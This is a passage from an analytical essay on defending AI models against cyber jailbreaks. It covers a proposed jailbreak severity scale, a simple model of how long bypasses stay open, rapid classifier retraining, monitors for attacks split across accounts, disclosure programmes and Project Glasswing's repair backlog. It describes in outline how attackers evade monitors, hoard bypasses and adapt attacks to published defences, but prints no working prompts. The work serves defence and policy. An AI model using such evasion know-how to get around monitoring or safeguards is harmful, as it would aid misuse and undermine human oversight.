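The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this judgement in a post, and Poireault also attributes it to the company. Without CAISI's own account, readers cannot tell what it tested, for how long, or what reservations it had. If Anthropic has relayed their view accurately, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls and treated the safeguards as inadequate.

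Fable 5's safeguards held in the July test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. This is some independent evidence from after the return, but FAR.AI did not design the test to find narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute nobody had an agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on four scores:

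| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up greatly |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
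| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak could score high for capability gain because it helps even expert hackers, but low for ease of weaponization because only an expert at prompting language models can make it work.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired weakness.

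Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because an attacker could have entered a great many undefended systems. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

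Some invented scores show how sharply the result changes. Suppose the 2021 jailbreak earned 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it worked on only one vulnerability, 3 for ease and 2 for discoverability:

**total in 2021 = 4 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 9**

Today the capability score would be 0, so the assessor would stop there and ignore the 5 points from the other criteria. The model produced the same output in both cases, and nobody has repaired its safeguards.

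This treatment fits the idea of uplift, but it has the odd effect that a jailbreak's score can change whenever a rival releases a stronger model, as with Anthropic's dual-use categories. Assessors therefore have to keep revising their scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity score for software flaws, has a base score that does not depend on what other tools can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. Copying CVSS too closely would remove the comparison with other tools that the Log4Shell example relies on.

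The baseline can also become circular. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, both behind safeguards, and attackers find a jailbreak for each. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained something new. A workable rule would include in the baseline only what an attacker could get without either jailbreak.

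### Who would do the scoring?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. Someone who believed the same technique worked on harder flaws could give it a high capability score, and its breadth and ease would then affect the rating too. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on the first criterion, capability gain, which is also the hardest for an outsider to check. An assessor must know which weaker models to compare and give them the same code without hinting where the flaw is, because a model that finds a flaw after being pointed to the right file has not matched one that searched the whole program.

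A developer has an interest in a low score because a high one means urgent repairs, more annoyed customers and possibly another government intervention as expensive as the one in June. The rule against lowering the provisional level offers limited protection, since the developer could score capability gain leniently. Small differences matter because the levels are exponential. If each level were five times as serious as the one below it (an invented ratio), scoring a jailbreak two levels too low would understate its seriousness by a factor of 25.

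Other pressures push in the opposite direction. A developer that rated a jailbreak CJS-0 shortly before criminals used it would lose the trust of customers and regulators. People who report jailbreaks may also exaggerate, since a severe finding brings more attention and sometimes more money. But the developer usually makes the final decision. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so they have reason to take the complaint seriously.

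CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and judge its severity before the government decides how to respond. Their criteria would overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, though it matters in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes many steps.

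Government assessors would be more independent of the product, but politics could still influence them. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Axios reports that the administration dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after she criticised the order. The Frontier Model Forum, which has also proposed a scale, represents the developers whose products it would grade.

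A better arrangement would separate the scoring from the decision to act. The developer could publish its scores with reasons, and an outside laboratory with access to the jailbreak could repeat the comparison with weaker models. That comparison needs no secret intelligence and, for a report as small as Amazon's, might take only a few days. The jailbreak could stay confidential. If this check had existed in June, officials could have asked the laboratory to try the jailbreak on harder flaws before deciding whether to shut the model down.

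## Can defenders repair safeguards faster than attackers find new ways through?

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after Amazon's report targets one technique, and people will find others. How well a model is protected on any given day therefore depends partly on how often attackers find a new working technique and how long each one keeps working.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose attackers find working bypasses at an average rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), and each one stays open for an average time T before the developer closes it. Then:

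**average number of open bypasses = λT**

If the discoveries come at random moments, independently of one another, it is also possible to work out how often attackers have at least one open bypass:

**share of time with at least one open = 1 − e^(−λT)**

Here e is about 2.718. If attackers find one new way through per 30-day month and defenders take three days to close it, λT is 0.1 and the share is about 10%. If defenders take 30 days, λT is 1 and the share is about 63%.

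| | Each stays open 3 days | Each stays open 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery a month | 10% | 63% |
| Four discoveries a month | 33% | 98% |

Only the product of the rate at which attackers discover bypasses (λ) and the time a bypass stays open (T) matters, so a developer gains as much by halving T as by building a classifier that halves λ.

T is the time a developer takes to notice a bypass plus the time it takes to repair it. If attackers discover one bypass a month, a developer that takes 20 days to notice and two days to repair has an open bypass 52% of the time. Halving the repair time lowers this only to 50%, while halving the time to notice lowers it to 33%.

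The model assumes that discoveries arrive at a steady rate and that a closed bypass stays closed. Discoveries probably cluster, because one new idea leads to many variations and each new AI model gives attackers a new target. Clustering concentrates the same number of open bypasses in fewer but worse periods. The model also counts every bypass equally, whether it unlocks one harmless task or a whole domain, and however many people know about it. Its percentages measure the opportunity for misuse, while the harm depends on who uses that opportunity.

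### Repairing from a few examples

Developers can repair a safeguard more easily than most companies can repair software. The safeguard runs on servers they control, so one update protects every customer at once. Ordinary software stays vulnerable until its maintainers write a repair and its users install it. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629 of them.

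The separate classifiers around a model are cheap to retrain, while retraining the model itself is slow and expensive. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, makes this point in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the group's July 2026 tests.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence can learn from very few attacks. The tests used six known kinds of jailbreak against three language models, and each model had a classifier that screened requests. The defence saw a small number of successful attacks of each kind. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind, applying the same approach to other harmful requests. The team tried five ways of using this material, and retraining the classifier on the imitations together with harmless requests worked best.

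After the defence had seen one example of each kind of attack, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions that the defence had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the team retrained the classifier on only repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks got through on average, compared with 1.3% when it used the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same public collection of chats, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably made this result look better.

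The experiment measured only the repair, because it began once the defender had an example. The team also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might design attacks to exploit it.

Developers have since begun to use the approach on live products, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Fable 5 was off sale for almost three weeks while the company reviewed the evidence with the government and trained the new classifier. If the model had stayed on sale during that time, and people had found one such bypass a month, attackers would have had an open bypass about half the time, according to the calculation above.

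Anthropic has since promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise does not include a deadline for finishing a repair.

### Noticing misuse across accounts

A developer can't repair a bypass it doesn't know about, and attackers who spread a project over many accounts are hard to notice. In a 2025 case, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets, and each piece of the work looked innocent. Anthropic recognised the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

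Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for attacks spread across accounts as the conversations happen. It gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones from other accounts. When a group collects several moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

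The team tested the new monitor on simulated traffic that mixed ordinary conversations with cyberattacks divided among accounts. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught only about 20% of these attacks at a modest rate of false alarms, though it caught almost all attacks that stayed within one conversation. The new monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

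This advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, but a real service may have many thousands. The monitor could therefore help much less in practice, or need a larger budget for reviewing suspicious groups.

Brown and colleagues also let red-teamers attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The findings helped the team strengthen the monitor. They also showed that it could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts. A developer with records of earlier attempts can therefore detect attackers who keep adapting.

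### Who keeps the records

Before Fable 5, eligible business customers could use Anthropic's models with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic did not store their requests or the models' answers. In June, Anthropic ended that option for Mythos-class models and began keeping all their traffic for 30 days. It said the records would help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and identify false positives. It also said it would not train models on the data and would log every time an employee looked at it.

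After somebody reports a bypass, the developer can also search the past 30 days of stored traffic for other people who used it and see whether it did any harm before the repair. But 30 days is short compared with a serious weapons project. If an attacker spread the work over three months, the developer would never have more than a third of the record at once, unless an early warning led it to keep the data for an investigation.

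Many companies, particularly banks and others in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic dropped it after they objected, less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the records in its own cloud storage with its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, nobody at Anthropic has to read the exchanges.

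The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Until these customers move to the new system, nobody can review their past traffic for signs of a slow attack.

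Customer review has an advantage because a bank's security team, for example, knows which employees have permission to test its systems. It works badly if the person who receives the warning is involved in the misuse. It may also make it harder to piece together an attack that uses stolen accounts at several companies, since each company sees only its own warnings. And if an unfamiliar jailbreak stays in a customer's files, Anthropic can't use it to retrain a classifier.

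OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August. Such a signal would alert the developer directly, but it may contain too little information about the attack to show what needs repairing.

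### What attackers have in their favour

Attackers can keep a bypass secret, and one person who uses it a few times a week may look like any other customer. Gleave compares such a jailbreak to a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can quietly exploit a zero-day against a few systems, but using it against millions will attract attention and lead to a repair. Secrecy therefore protects a careful attacker better than a criminal group that wants to sell access or run thousands of frauds.

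Attackers also choose when to act. Suppose a group is saving three bypasses for a particular date, and each has a 50% chance of still working then. If the chances are independent, the group has an 87.5% chance that at least one will work. A developer can reduce this chance by changing its safeguards often, even without knowing about any of the three bypasses. If frequent changes cut each bypass's chance of survival to 20%, the group's chance falls to 49%. It may fall further in practice, because one update could close all three.

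Attackers also pass on their jailbreaking skills. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Attackers don't have to rely only on human skill, because by 2026 researchers had reported attacks that search for jailbreaks automatically.

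Attackers also benefit from knowing how a defence works, and developers publish a good deal about theirs so that others can check and copy them. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, reported that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences defeated most of them.

Google reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection, a related problem in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared three attacks on eight defences, with and without adapting each attack to the defence. The adapted version did at least as well as the unadapted one in 16 of the 24 cases. Google suspects that in some of the others the defence gave the attack misleading feedback, which slowed the search for a way through without removing the weakness. A developer could mistake the adapted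 attack's weaker results for real protection.

### Does this work against a live service?

In a laboratory, researchers can usually attack a defence thousands of times without losing access to it. A live service can notice the failures, ban the account and use the attempts as training examples. An attacker then has to pay for new accounts as well as for using the model:

**cost of accounts = attempts needed ÷ attempts before a ban × price of an account**

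In a made-up example, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts and loses each account after 200, so they must buy 50 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts cost $250. If every new account required a $100 deposit, the deposits would total $5,000. If the service also began banning accounts after 20 attempts, the attacker would need 500 accounts and $50,000 in deposits.

Bans are currently weak because replacement accounts are easy to get. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic bars people in China from opening accounts, but that everyone Gleave knows there has one. Resellers offer a cheap way around the restriction. Gleave would require a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without requiring identity documents. A deposit would also exclude some honest users with little money, and it would do little to deter government hackers.

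A service can detect only the probing that happens on it. Attackers can practise on a different model first, though Gleave says that attacks developed with full access to one model now work less well on others because companies train their models in more varied ways. Fable 5 notifies users when it has handed their request to a weaker model, which is honest and fair to customers but also lets attackers see which attempts failed.

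The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that a defence has weaknesses, but weaker evidence that someone could find and use them unnoticed. The same caution applies to the hours that the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to break commercial models, because they worked with the developers' cooperation and did not have to hide from their fraud teams. Outsiders have little evidence of how often live services catch attackers who do have to hide.

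### Reporting a bypass

Developers learn of a bypass fastest when a friendly researcher reports it. Suppose reported bypasses stay open for three days and unreported ones for 30. With one discovery a month, attackers would have an open bypass 17% of the time if a tenth of discoveries went unreported, and 42% of the time if half did.

Developers can collect some of these reports before attackers have access. In Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, the company invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed. After release, the arrangements vary widely. Gleave and Barton-Cooper described them in August 2026:

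| Developer and subject | How an outsider can report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone can report one, without a secrecy agreement or payment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programmes for accepted researchers who sign a secrecy agreement |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Any vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks |

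Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not properly explain how they got it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this claim, at least for variations on known attacks.

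In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address with evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Overwork could explain the lack of a further response, but developers also have a legal incentive to ignore such reports. If a developer acknowledges a weakness and someone later exploits it, the acknowledgment could help victims prove negligence.

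Secrecy agreements are reasonable while a jailbreak is unrepaired, because criminals could use it if a researcher published it. But under Anthropic's weapons bounty, participants need the company's consent to disclose even resolved jailbreaks, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival, which then stays exposed after the first company repairs its safeguards. In Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, researchers can alert other affected developers, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

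Researchers and developers also disagree about which reports matter. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, one developer replied that they were "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as its highest priority. The severity scale Anthropic drafted after the June shutdown may help with cyber jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover weapons.

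Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that AI has no formal disclosure process comparable to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Arguing over jailbreak claims in public is a poor substitute. Neither side tends to offer much evidence that others can reproduce, so readers end up deciding which institution they trust.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by a published standard and inform every affected developer at the same time. Researchers would keep the details secret for a limited period and could then publish their work. The proposal follows the example of CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws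 to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to repair its model, which would give outsiders real figures for part of T. It would have to guard its files, because a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks for every major model would be very valuable to thieves.

### Gleave's optimism and Davies's caution

Gleave has worked on attacks against machine-learning systems for a decade, and for much of that time argued that attackers had the advantage. By the summer of 2026, Gleave had come to think that defenders have the advantage in stopping a model from giving long, detailed help with something harmful, provided developers use the best available methods.

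Part of the reason is that an attacker has to get many things right. Researchers can fool an image classifier with a tiny change to a picture because they need only one wrong label. To get help with a weapon, an attacker needs the model to understand the task and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering the classifiers, later reviews or account checks. A wide safety margin makes this even harder. Gleave says FAR.AI's experts take weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models, and heavy use of it soon leads to a repair.

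Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, sounded less hopeful in December 2025 and thought the field was still a long way from solving the problem. Whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team responded with more sophisticated attacks, and Davies expected this to continue wherever determined attackers were interested.

Gleave agrees with Davies that a persistent, well-resourced expert can still get through, and expects safeguards mainly to buy time for other protections. Davies agrees with Gleave that some safeguards have improved a great deal. They disagree about whether the effort needed to find each new bypass will grow faster than attackers' ability to find it. Gleave's account is more recent, but neither includes a long enough series of measurements to settle the question.

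The answer also depends on how long an attacker needs the model. The table shows how long two projects would take an attacker who needs three weeks to find each bypass and starts looking for the next only when defenders fix the last one. These times include the search.

| Work needed from the unguarded model | Bypasses stay open 3 days | Bypasses stay open 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 days | 22 days |
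| 30 days | 240 days, using ten bypasses | 51 days, using one |

Fast repair extends a seven-week weapons project to eight months and makes the attacker search for a bypass nine more times, during which the developer might notice them. It does not delay someone who needs the model for only a day. Peng and colleagues likewise warned in 2024 against relying on rapid response alone if one harmful answer could directly cause great damage. A capable attacker might also search for the second bypass while using the first, which would shorten the eight months considerably.

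## Does giving defenders the capability first offset its later misuse?

Repairing a safeguard quickly does little to stop an attacker who needs the model for only a day. It would be better to have already repaired the attacker's target, which is why defenders are given access to a model before its wider release.

Giving defenders the capability first makes most sense if attackers will eventually get a similar model anyway. Repairing a flaw protects against every model that could have found it, including a rival company's. But defenders have to finish enough repairs before attackers get such a model.

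### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic warned that securing the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months, so the defenders' head start could end before the work was finished.

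By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, so even the enlarged project reached only a small fraction of them. In October the company moved existing members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

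In August Anthropic also announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source software. It said the grants would pay for repairing flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. The grants are credits for using Claude. The original commitment was also mostly credits, with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, so cash makes up about 3% of the combined total. Projects can use the credits to automate work, but not to pay volunteers to read reports and test repairs.

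### Following one flaw

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code used by billions of devices. A head start protects one of those devices only if people complete five steps in time:

1. Someone finds the flaw. Mythos Preview also built an exploit that could forge security certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine.
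2. Someone checks that the flaw is real. Anthropic usually has one of six outside security firms reproduce a flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. The finder privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic's policy in 2026 was normally to give them 90 days before publishing the details.
4. The maintainers write and release a repair, which wolfSSL's had done by 22 May.
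5. Device makers add the repaired code to their products, and owners install the update.

Anthropic tracks the first four steps for open-source software, but warns that a released repair may not be widely installed. Until people install it, the repair can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out where the flaw was. The condition for protecting a device is:

**time to find + check + report + repair + install < head start**

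Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw on the first day of Glasswing, and checking, reporting and repairing it takes seven weeks. Half of the remaining devices then install the repair every four weeks. (These figures are invented.) Only 29% of the devices would have had the repair when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, nine weeks after launching Glasswing.

Fable 5 had safeguards, so a better end date for the head start may be the arrival of a comparable model without them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was such a model. The US testing body CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about 23 weeks after Glasswing began. By then 94% of the devices in the example would have been safe. If the flaw had first waited 13 weeks for someone to check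 it, only about 40% would have been safe.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, but the first arrived in less than four.

Defenders who control every step of fixing their software benefit most. Mozilla writes its own browser and sends updates straight to users. The owner of a device that contains wolfSSL has to wait for an update from the device's manufacturer, which may have stopped supporting it.

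### The repair backlog

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed in November, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

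The share is three times as high, at 12%, on Anthropic's dashboard, the source of the earlier figure of 629 repairs for 5,087 reported flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compared the two sources. It found that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

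The trend also depends on the source. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so by that count maintainers made about 208 more by early November.

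Maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, but this explains just part of the backlog. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 repairs known in November were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November.

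This backlog is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. The average presumably covers only the flaws repaired by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, and so leaves out the slow cases that were still unrepaired.

Some reports also describe flaws that don't need repairing. About 63% of the reported flaws went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. If each rejected report took two hours (an invented figure), the 19 together took about a working week.

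Claude tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidates. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

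The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic had withheld the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. It publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one so that it can later prove it hasn't changed the details. But a hash can't show whether a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to wait to judge most of the findings.

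The public ledger also leaves out what may be Glasswing's best results. KIberblick points out that it doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger covers open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work and repairs are likely to be slowest.

### Can AI speed up the repairs?

Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over 20 times the 97 open-source repairs recorded by 22 May, although Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Differences in how serious or difficult the flaws were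 could also explain some of it.

KIberblick's AI-assisted scanner provides a small example of fast open-source repair. It found 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had repaired 80% of them by November. KIberblick checks every finding and includes a demonstration that maintainers can reproduce. This work is slow, and KIberblick has a reason to advertise its own tool, but the result suggests that the quality of reports can matter more than their number.

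Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets open-source projects request reports straight from the model, without waiting for human review. *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For them, it could remove weeks of delay. If an overloaded project used it, the backlog would only move from Anthropic to the project's volunteers, and some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

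Many Glasswing partners also use the model to check new code before they release it. This may be the most valuable use in the long run, because users don't have to install patches for flaws that were fixed before release. It does not, however, fix flaws in software already in use.

### Shorter deadlines

The longer a flaw waits for repair, the more likely it is that someone else will find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case described by VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a repair well before Anthropic reported it. Defenders found these flaws, but attackers with similar tools could find the same ones.

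In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days before it publishes any other. If attackers had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of finding a given flaw each day, they would have a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30.

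The shorter deadline reduces this risk only if maintainers can meet it. If a repair still takes 60 days, publication on day 30 lets attackers read about the flaw a month before it is fixed. Anthropic says it will agree on other timetables for flaws that can't be fixed so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. It also plans to keep sending a patch or other remedy with its reports where possible.

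### Why the totals don't show who is winning

Figures for the whole software industry are just as hard to interpret. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If the total doubled while the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, on these figures from at most 700 to about 1,400. That number doesn't measure damage, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against millions of computers.

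*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. This is good evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find and that a large company can repair them quickly. But the count doesn't measure how many flaws remain or how many customers have installed the repairs, so the rise could mean that software is getting safer or that people are discovering how unsafe it already was.

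VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let strangers read a website's database. At the industry's 1.4% rate, attackers would have exploited about six. The difference could mean that early repair worked, that these flaws were less useful to attackers, or that attackers have had less time to use them.

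Researchers would get better evidence by measuring how many systems were still vulnerable when attackers became able to exploit each flaw, and how much damage followed. They would also have to estimate what would have happened without the head start. Fixing flaws that attackers would never have exploited brings little benefit, but one repair in a widely used library could prevent a disaster, which would then never appear in any statistics.

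### When better tools favour defenders

The offence-defence balance usually means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. People also use the phrase for the amount of damage or the likelihood of conflict, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out. An AI model that made attacks more common but less damaging could therefore shift the balance towards attack by one measure and towards defence by another.

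Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in cybersecurity, additional investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently of one another. Defenders repair a share r of what they find in time. Then:

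**flaws that attackers can use = N × p × (1 − p × r)**

The table gives the result for a program with 1,000 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 | 803 |

If defenders repair everything they find, the number of usable flaws rises at first and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result would suggest. If they repair half or less, the number never falls, however good both sides become at finding flaws. The last column uses the repair rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which is probably lower than the final rate will be because maintainers are still working through the reports.

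The ability to find software flaws is improving much faster than the ability to repair them. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Giving defenders better tools for finding flaws will do little for a project that can't repair the ones it already knows about.

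The calculation treats the two sides' discoveries as independent, but attackers and defenders with similar models will often find the same flaws. This makes repairs more valuable, because they remove the flaws attackers are most likely to use, but it also makes a backlog of unrepaired flaws more dangerous. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that the favourable result at high investment assumes that defenders invest. A head start does not help an organisation that spends nothing on security.

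### Adaptation buffers

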